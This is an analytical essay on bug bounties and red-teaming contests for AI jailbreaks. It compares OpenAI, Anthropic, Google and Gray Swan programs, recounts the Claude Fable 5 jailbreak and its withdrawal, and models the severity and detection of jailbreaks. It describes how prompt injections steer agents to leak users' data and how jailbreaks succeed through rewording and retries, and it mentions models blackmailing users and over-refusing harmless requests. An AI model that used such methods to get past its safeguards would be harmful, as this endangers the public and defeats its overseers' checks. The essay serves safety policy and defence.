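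Participants could also leak details of an unreleased product, or find a jailbreak and keep it to use or sell after launch. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic reported this happening, but it would be hard to detect. In May 2025, Anthropic avoided part of the risk by testing its new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already public, so participants didn't need access to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model makes little difference, because the classifiers provide most of the protection. Using a public model wouldn't work for testing how well a new model itself refuses dangerous requests.

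Screening participants reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people searching. Fewer than half of those Anthropic invited in 2024 became active. Strict screening may also turn away people with unusual skills, which are one of the main reasons to pay outsiders.

A contest with set questions can make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. In the 2024 bounty, the easiest question had more than 30 successful answers and the hardest had four, so a different set of questions could have changed the result considerably. Sharma and colleagues also found that many high-scoring answers contained the right terms but would have been of little practical use, which made the safeguards look weaker than they were. A contest can also make safeguards look stronger than they are, because a real attacker can keep trying after it closes and might care about a question that wasn't on the list.

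## What do AI developers pay outsiders to find after release?

OpenAI and Anthropic also run fairly new bounties for jailbreaks of released models, so hunters can keep trying for as long as attackers can. In 2023, OpenAI offered up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but told people to report model safety problems through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, it did so because these problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Most AI bounties still follow this reasoning and pay for reports of attacks on users or the company but not for jailbreaks, which only a few private programs cover.

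### OpenAI's biology bounty

The first round, in July 2025, covered only ChatGPT agent. Besides the $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several different prompts, and possibly smaller amounts for partial success. Participants needed an invitation or a successful application, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI.

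OpenAI repeated the offer for GPT-5 that September. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that a winning prompt must not trigger moderation, which made the test more realistic because a real attacker would also want to avoid attention.

The next year's round on GPT-5.5 used five questions and lasted about three months, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The round covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July 2026, OpenAI made the program continuous, began accepting applications at any time, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to the last weeks of the GPT-5.5 round.

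Cutting the number of questions from ten to five may have helped hunters as much as doubling the reward. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80 percent chance of working on each question, independently of the others. It would work on all ten questions about 11 percent of the time, and on all five about 33 percent of the time. OpenAI may have made the questions harder, so the real difference could be smaller.

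A continuous program also brings new models into scope as they come out, and each one may set off a new burst of reports.

### What the other developers cover

Anthropic's continuing program pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, according to the forum post. Applicants must show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic counts the bounty among the safeguards it uses to meet AI Safety Level 3, its standard for models that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

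Anthropic also opened a public form for submitting universal jailbreaks in May 2025. The form included a biological weapons question for testing the jailbreaks. The company promised to contact successful submitters within seven days but didn't promise to pay them.

Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, according to the same post. The highest rewards are for attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak a user's private information. Google also pays for reports of ways to steal a model's confidential parameters, but not for reports of ways to make a model produce forbidden content.

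In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that Meta's bug bounty accepted only reports of privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract a model's training data. The institute listed no bounty program for xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant, which began in 2023 as a program for the AI version of Bing, has also focused on security flaws and excluded answers that are merely offensive or wrong.

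OpenAI has two public programs, one for ordinary security flaws and one for safety problems. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reported that the safety program pays up to $7,500 and focuses on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content don't qualify.

| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Entry and secrecy | Duration |
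|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology, 2025 | Universal jailbreaks | $25,000 | Approved applicants, non-disclosure agreement | Separate rounds |
| OpenAI biology, from July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Approved applicants, non-disclosure agreement | Continuous |
| Anthropic jailbreak program | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Approved applicants, non-disclosure agreement | Continuous |
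| OpenAI safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets | $7,500 | Public | Continuous |
| OpenAI security, from November 2026 | Ordinary vulnerabilities | $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Continuous |
| Google AI products | Attacks on users, leaks, model theft | $20,000 | Public | Continuous |

The public programs mostly cover attacks that have an identifiable victim. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that someone else's AI agent will read, and the agent may then send that person's data to the attacker. This resembles an ordinary software vulnerability because the attacker gets something that belongs to another user, and engineers can sometimes fix it by limiting what the agent may do.

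With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. The people at risk may never have used the product, so they can't complain to the developer or switch to a competitor. A developer that cares only about its customers therefore has less reason to pay for reports of jailbreaks than for reports of flaws that harm those customers, even when a jailbreak could do much more harm.

### The gap between the two rewards

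In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for a security flaw to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak.

The headline figure makes the difference look larger than it is. Only exceptional critical flaws qualify for a base reward of up to $100,000, and the rest of that figure comes from bonuses for good reports and for loyalty to the program. Other critical flaws in main products such as ChatGPT have a base reward of at most $30,000, so a universal jailbreak pays more than most critical security flaws before bonuses.

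The remaining gap could mean that OpenAI worries more about its own losses than about harm to outsiders. A break-in can expose many customers at once and hurt the company directly. Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in 2026, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. A biological attack could do far more damage, but mostly to people with no connection to OpenAI. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a vendor ignores damage to such people when it sets its bounty.

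A jailbreak can also seriously harm the model's developer. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that one jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls.

However, more ordinary reasons could explain the gap. Brokers and criminals buy software flaws, so a company may have to pay more to get them reported. Fewer people probably want to buy a biology jailbreak, just as few wanted flaws in Microsoft's browser preview. An exceptional security flaw may also take more work to find.

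A reward shows what a developer will pay for one finding, which can differ greatly from its total spending on the problem. Ten jailbreak rewards of $50,000 would cost more than two security rewards of $172,000. OpenAI may also spend far more on classifiers and its own biology testers than on either bounty. I think the gap between the two rewards is therefore only weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities.

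It is unclear whether OpenAI's $50,000 reward attracts enough skilled people. If universal jailbreaks took as long to find as in Anthropic's public challenge, the reward would pay about $13.50 per hour of searching. Experts can expect to earn more, but they may also be able to choose security work that pays more often.

Pogorelec reports that the November changes more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. This could be an expensive way to get more reports. If hunters respond as weakly as they did overall at Google, quadrupling the average reward would bring in about 60 percent more bugs and multiply total rewards by about six and a half.

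Other changes are more targeted. A five-level loyalty scheme pays regular contributors larger bonuses, which gives them a reason not to move on to newer programs. Short campaigns pay separate bonuses to people who test newly launched features. OpenAI also said it would pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days if the new rates were higher. Hunters who expect this to happen again have less reason to hold back a flaw while waiting for a higher reward.

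### Buying a contest

Developers can also pay another company to run a contest. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Arena, where people compete online for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until November 2.

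A contest has some advantages of both salaries and bounties. The sponsors know the total prize money in advance, as they would with a salary, but they pay contestants for results. Several developers can share the cost of building the tests and attracting contestants. A contest can also compare different companies' models on the same tasks, which a developer's own bounty normally can't do.

Setting up a contest is a large part of the work. Gray Swan builds simulated environments for the agents, then tests whether an agent could escape from them. It monitors the agents during the contest, and its rules require a human to be in charge of each agent. Contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent can be excluded from this contest and later ones. These precautions cost money, so the full cost of the search is more than $300,000.

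The public contest uses models with their safeguards in place. For some private work, Gray Swan gives vetted people access to models without safeguards, under non-disclosure agreements. A developer can use the public contest to find out how effective its safeguards are, and the private work to learn what a model could do if those safeguards failed.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In the first contest, in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved.

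If he is right, developers that raise their rewards may partly be competing for the same experts, and training new people would help more in the long run. The relaunched Arena has exercises for beginners, certificates and a way for strong performers to move into paid testing. Gray Swan sells access to skilled testers, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But the explanation is consistent with what happened at Anthropic, where experts outside the bounty found jailbreaks that the participants had missed.

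### Complaints about scope and secrecy

The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that the current programs are too narrow. It proposes that every developer pay for reports of jailbreaks that substantially help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and for reports of dangerous behavior by the model itself, such as blackmailing a user.

OpenAI says it excludes forbidden content from its public safety program because such cases are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This is a fair argument against paying for minor jailbreaks, because a developer could receive thousands of slightly different ways to get the same rude answer, and retraining the model for each would be hopeless. The argument is weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because OpenAI already pays for those in its biology program.

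The author also objects to a rule in OpenAI's public program that a problem must be reproducible at least half the time. A less reliable attack can still be dangerous because an attacker can try again. If a method works one time in ten, someone who tries it 20 times has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule makes more sense for a closely monitored product, where the developer may catch some attackers after several failures. OpenAI does accept less reliable attacks with a high impact, but the researcher has to prove that the result wasn't a fluke.

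The secrecy terms are harder to judge. OpenAI has good reason to keep a working biology jailbreak secret, since publishing it could help someone cause serious harm. But the 2025 secrecy agreements covered everything participants found, and the announcements gave no date after which they could publish, whereas ordinary coordinated disclosure eventually lets finders discuss their work.

A permanent ban on publication makes a bounty less attractive to anyone who also wants recognition. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, hunters respond to the sum of money and reputational gain, so a developer that removes the reputational gain should pay more. It could instead let participants publish a summary that leaves out the method, which would cost almost nothing.

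The forum post's author also complains that nobody outside OpenAI can see which reports it accepts or why. When the post was written, the public safety program had rewarded six problems, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation for these low figures is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have been strict about what it paid for. The author dates the program to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, so the six rewards may cover a much shorter period than the author assumed.

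Publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, without the dangerous details, would help distinguish between these explanations. It would also save hunters from working on problems that don't qualify.

The author also suggests letting less experienced people into private programs after a trial in a test environment, with an AI model grading their attempts. This might find talented people whom the current screening misses, but it would also create more work when AI-generated reports are already overwhelming some software bounties. Anthropic has said it keeps a bounty private so that it can respond promptly. The value of opening it up depends heavily on whether automated grading is accurate enough to handle the extra submissions.

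### A report that stayed open

Even a well-designed bounty does little good if the developer doesn't act on the reports it receives. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* warned about two methods that worked on several companies' models. The center, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, helps researchers report flaws that affect many vendors. It credited David Kuszmar with reporting the first method and said vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak.

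In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, Kuszmar (2026) described several such weaknesses in July and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into model safety. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Kuszmar had told Anthropic about two methods that worked on Claude, and that the company had marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried one again and said the same prompts still worked. He also said Anthropic hadn't answered his reports about it.

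This is one researcher's account, so it doesn't establish how Anthropic usually handles reports. How serious the remaining problem was is also unclear. The methods had produced dangerous information on subjects from illegal drugs to uranium enrichment across different companies' models, but Claude may not have given all of it. Anthropic's strictest classifiers cover a narrow set of subjects, so a method could work for drugs and still fail for biological weapons.

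The account does point to a weakness in treating a jailbreak report as closed, because each new model is trained separately and a repair to one may not carry over to the next. A developer can guard against this by keeping every accepted jailbreak and trying it on each new version before release. Rerunning an old test costs very little compared with paying someone to find the same problem again, and the developer could tell the original finder the result.

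### What developers disclose about spending

AI developers publish their maximum rewards much more often than what they actually pay. Anthropic is a partial exception. It paid $95,000 in its 2024 bounty, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that it paid $55,000 in the 2025 public challenge. The $150,000 total is about the yearly cost of the browser developer in the earlier comparison, but it excludes the cost of the staff who ran the programs and checked the answers. Anthropic's estimates imply that participants spent at least 6,700 hours searching, or more than three years of full-time work.

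Less is public about OpenAI's safety bounty. Six rewards of $250 to $7,500 each would total between $1,500 and $45,000. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that a separate grant program had funded 28 research projects in two years, on subjects including prompt injection. Grants are another way to pay outsiders for effort rather than results, but the number of projects doesn't show how much money the program gave out.

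No major AI developer appears to publish how much it spends on internal testing and how much on bounties. Outsiders can't calculate the split from the reward lists, because the largest costs are probably salaries and computing. A developer could fix this without revealing anything useful to attackers by publishing its yearly spending on its own testers, contracted testers, rewards and triage, along with the number of serious jailbreaks found through each.

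### What the law requires

Developers aren't completely free to choose the split, because the law requires some testing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red teaming). They must also document this testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay.

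California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

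These laws don't require a bounty or set a minimum budget for testing, so a developer could comply with all three and pay outsiders nothing. In Europe, though, it couldn't skip its own adversarial testing before releasing a model of this kind and rely on hunters to find the problems later. The laws define reportable incidents mostly by actual harm or a serious loss of control, so a jailbreak that a hunter reports privately before anyone misuses it usually won't count.

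## What did the release of Claude Fable 5 show about testing before launch?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and took it offline three days later over a jailbreak that outsiders had found. The model came back on July 1. The tests before launch had predicted fairly accurately what outsiders would find, but they did little to prepare Anthropic for the government's reaction.

### What the tests found

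Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defending important software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to keep those abilities from everyone else. When they flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

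For the tests described in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote a set of offensive hacking tasks that its older models could usually complete. If testers couldn't get a protected model to complete one, the reason was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |
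| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, with partial success on longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days | One serious task and several simpler ones |
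| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak during the bounty testing, which the launch post put at "over 1,000 hours". That figure makes the evidence sound more direct than it was, because nearly all of those hours seem to have gone into the public contest, run with Gray Swan, where people attacked a different model with similar safeguards. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks, and that the private contest was short and its identity checks limited the number of participants.

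The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic switched to paying participants by the hour to keep them engaged. If successes are rare enough, few hunters will accept the risk of earning nothing, so the developer has to pay for effort rather than results.

The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It made more progress in a few days than the public contest had in 1,000 hours, and it was still testing when Anthropic launched the model. The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took didn't measure how robust the safeguards were. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, so it launched knowing that someone would probably get through eventually.

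### The claim that Anthropic disputed

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) accepted that someone had. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic disputed this, saying that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the published answers and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company added that overcoming the model's refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers, which are its main protection against the most dangerous uses.

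A second outside account suggests that some bypasses worked from the start. 0DIN is a company that runs a bounty for AI flaws. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8. One of Anthropic's partners had tried 30 public jailbreaks before launch, and none worked. The two results may be compatible, because the partner tested only requests about cyberattacks and 0DIN may have counted jailbreaks on other subjects. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that bounties find flaws.

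Hall attributes the withdrawal to a single viral jailbreak, but Anthropic and most press reports attribute it to a separate finding by Amazon researchers.

### The jailbreak that Amazon found

Amazon's researchers were testing the newly released model when they found a way to get information from it that could help with a cyberattack. They promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

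The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality and saw no other way to comply, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

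The government didn't publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* names a 2018 export control law as its most likely basis. The Commerce Department has often used that law to send private letters restricting chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

Accounts of the jailbreak's severity differ sharply. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the method in Amazon's report led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

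Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the report and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Her view somewhat supports Anthropic's account, but Anthropic had given her the report, and the other five companies may have found something more serious. The safeguards also failed in at least one respect, because they let through an exploit, and Anthropic's later list of what the classifiers should stop includes writing exploits. An attacker could, however, have got this particular exploit elsewhere.

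Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also raises more false alarms. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It is unclear how much each change influenced the decision.

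### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the dispute was about how severe a jailbreak has to be before a developer withdraws a product. Anthropic is developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores for capability gain (how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

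If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. By this reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak was probably informational if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, and much more serious if the account in Fox Business is right. The scale can't establish which account is true, but it does show that testers need to check how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do.

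A developer can use the severity levels to set bounties. If each level is four times as serious as the last, rewards of $500, $2,000, $8,000 and $32,000 for levels 1 to 4 would pay the same amount per unit of severity. They would also give a hunter who finds a minor jailbreak a reason to check whether it leads to something worse, instead of reporting ten variations of it.

If bounties were based on the full score, a hunter who leaked a jailbreak could earn more than one who kept it secret. Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is already public. It would be better to base rewards on the other three scores and use discoverability only to decide how urgently to fix the problem.

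For repairs, the developer should also consider how long each one takes. Suppose a medium jailbreak does 4 units of expected harm a day and takes one day to fix, while a high-severity one does 16 units a day and takes ten days. If one team has to fix both, the total harm is

$$4 \times 1 + 16 \times 11 = 180$$

if it starts with the medium one, and

$$16 \times 10 + 4 \times 11 = 204$$

if it starts with the high-severity one. The quick repair should come first. A critical jailbreak doing 64 units a day would justify starting with the ten-day repair. Anthropic says it will begin temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms how severe they are.

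*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a similar scale that usefully distinguishes between jailbreaks that work for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out itself. The UK institute's jailbreak worked well on single questions but unreliably on long tasks, a difference that Anthropic's four scores don't directly capture. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and grade jailbreaks, so that developers aren't the only judges of their own failures.

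Along with the scale, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Its announcements of the program didn't mention rewards, while those for its biology bounty did. If the program doesn't pay, it will mostly attract people who have already found something or who want recognition.

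### What finding nothing can show

The absence of a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours sounds reassuring, but a model with this many users will face far more than 1,000 hours of attacks. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then $e^{-1000r}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

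$$e^{-1000r} = 0.05, \qquad r = \frac{\ln 20}{1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000}.$$

If the rate had been above 3 per 1,000 hours, the testers would very probably have found at least one. But the rate could still be just below that, in which case equally skilled testers would find about 30 in another 10,000 hours.

That is an upper limit, not a forecast, since the true rate could be close to zero. If you consider every rate equally likely before the test, 10,000 more hours would produce ten finds on average, with a 91 percent chance of at least one. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that favors low rates, reduces this chance to about 70 percent.

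Users can also accumulate 10,000 hours of jailbreak attempts quickly. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If there were 200 million users and one in 100,000 spent five hours trying to jailbreak it, their attempts would total 10,000 hours.

The same contest produced two narrow jailbreaks. At that rate, 10,000 hours would produce about 20, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 2 to 72. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect narrow jailbreaks soon after launch, and it described Amazon's as narrow. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

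These calculations depend on a constant rate of finding jailbreaks, which is doubtful. If testers find the easy jailbreaks first and the developer fixes them, the rate should fall, as it does in Brady and colleagues' testing model. It could also rise as attackers share methods. CNAS reports that the UK institute developed a much stronger way of finding jailbreaks in February 2026, so an hour of searching was probably more productive after that.

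The assumption of equal skill is even weaker. Most users are worse at jailbreaking than the people who enter contests for it, but a few are far better. According to CNAS, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. If a team is 20 times as productive as the average contestant, it can do in 500 hours what would take that contestant 10,000. Attackers can also use automated tools that the contest didn't allow.

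Smaller problems affect the numbers too. Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts. If the real figure was 500 hours, the upper limit doubles to 60 finds. But several people may find the same jailbreak, so 60 finds could require far fewer than 60 repairs.

### More testing, earlier testing or a faster response

Anthropic could have gotten a stronger guarantee by paying for more hours of testing. Lowering the upper limit to one find per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a find. At $75 an hour, that would cost $2.25 million and occupy about 175 people for a month. Anthropic could probably afford this, but it would still learn little about what the best attackers could do unless the testers were equally good. More hours of the same contest also probably wouldn't have eliminated every narrow jailbreak.

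Giving skilled outsiders earlier access looks like better value. Amazon was one of Glasswing's first partners, so Anthropic already trusted it with a model that had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Letting Amazon's researchers attack Fable 5 before launch would have added little risk of a leak. They found their jailbreak within about two days of the release, so even a week of early access might have been enough to find it before launch. The UK institute could also have used more time.

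It is less clear that Anthropic should have postponed the launch to run the outside tests. The withdrawal lasted about 18 days. Counting only lost sales, a week's delay would have been worthwhile if it had at least about a 40 percent chance of preventing the withdrawal (7 days divided by 18). Including the damage to customers' trust and any harm from misuse would lower that threshold. If Anthropic could have started the tests a week sooner without moving the launch date, a much smaller chance would have justified them.

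A launch with fewer problems might not have prevented the order either. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Another developer might have received a phone call instead of a shutdown over the same jailbreak, so the 18 days are a poor estimate of the disruption such a finding normally causes.

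The case for preparing a faster response is stronger. Anthropic had estimated that even simple adjustments to its classifiers take one to ten days, so it couldn't have trained a new one within a 90-minute deadline. It might have been able to switch temporarily to much broader blocking. Fable 5 already passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, and a tested switch that did the same for anything related to software security would have given engineers time to work on a fix. The government might not have accepted this, but Anthropic could have offered it as an alternative to removing the model.

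Anthropic had prepared by requiring that all Fable 5 traffic be kept for 30 days. This lets it look for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak, though it says the policy has real drawbacks with customers. Better customer verification might also have allowed a partial shutdown when the order came.

A developer also can't rely on having time to fix a flaw in private. Bounty participants usually agree to keep their findings secret, but Amazon found this jailbreak in its own testing. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, and the government still learned of the jailbreak within days.

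## Does the software evidence carry over to jailbreaks?

The case for combining internal testing with a bounty comes from software, and it rests on five premises:

- A flaw is a discrete thing that the vendor can identify and count.
- Once someone reports a flaw, the vendor can fix it.
- The fix reaches the people who use the product.
- Hunters find the flaws that attackers would otherwise find.
- Checking whether a report is valid costs little.

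Most of these premises are weaker for jailbreaks than for software bugs, which usually gives a developer reason to spend more on pre-release testing. The exception is the premise that fixes reach users, which holds better for a model on the developer's own servers than for most software.

### Telling one jailbreak from another

A typical software vulnerability is a mistake in particular lines of code, so if two people report the same mistake, the vendor can pay the first and close the second report as a duplicate. A jailbreak exploits something the model learned in training, and it may work only some of the time. If a second person submits a reworded version, the developer can't decide whether it is new by tracing both reports to the same line of code.

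Developers have mostly avoided this problem by paying only for universal jailbreaks and testing each one on a fixed set of questions. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that narrow jailbreaks are less worrying because a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of steps. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each step, the effort required would rise rapidly.

A jailbreak's reliability matters more when the attacker can't retry. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a single refusal ends it. A jailbreak that works 90 percent of the time at each step would get through all 50 about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for one that works 99 percent of the time. But if the attacker can repeat failed steps, the first jailbreak needs about 56 tries on average and the second about 51, so they are almost equally dangerous. The severity of a jailbreak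 therefore depends partly on how quickly the developer cuts off accounts after failed attempts, which a bug bounty hunter usually can't see.

In their joint post of September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) listed severity among the open questions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define a bounty program's scope clearly and to deal with the weaknesses found in internal reviews before launching it. This favors spending some of the budget before the launch, because the developer needs its test questions, marking schemes and rules on duplicates by then, and its own testers can use them too.

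### What a fix repairs

Developers can usually block a particular jailbreak once they know about it. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the best universal jailbreak from its automated testing succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards. After engineers added more protections, the same jailbreak succeeded on none.

However, that zero applies to one jailbreak. AISI also tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to AISI's reports. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. By launch, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

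A broader fix blocks more variants but can also block more harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested this on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent for Sol.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests, Astra would refuse 167 more harmful ones than its predecessor and about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each extra harmful one. That could easily be worthwhile when the harmful requests seek help with a biological weapon, but might not be when they involve a minor offense. SecureBio's harmless questions may also look more like harmful ones than ordinary questions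 do, in which case the actual number of extra harmless requests refused would be lower.

The trade-off can improve when a developer trains a new model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 gave safe responses to 96.1 percent of the most dangerous biology prompts but wrongly refused about 30 percent of harmless ones. For Astra, the figures were 99.8 percent and about 2 percent. A quick fix to a released model probably can't improve both figures this much, so the need for broad repairs favors spending earlier, on training and better classifiers.

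Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google excludes them from its bounty partly because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The OpenAI results give each side some support, because the company blocked the jailbreaks it knew about but outside experts kept finding more.

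A developer may also fail to act on a report it receives. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, at the address it gives for model safety problems, and received only an automated response. A developer in this position would gain more from paying someone to read its reports than from offering a larger reward.

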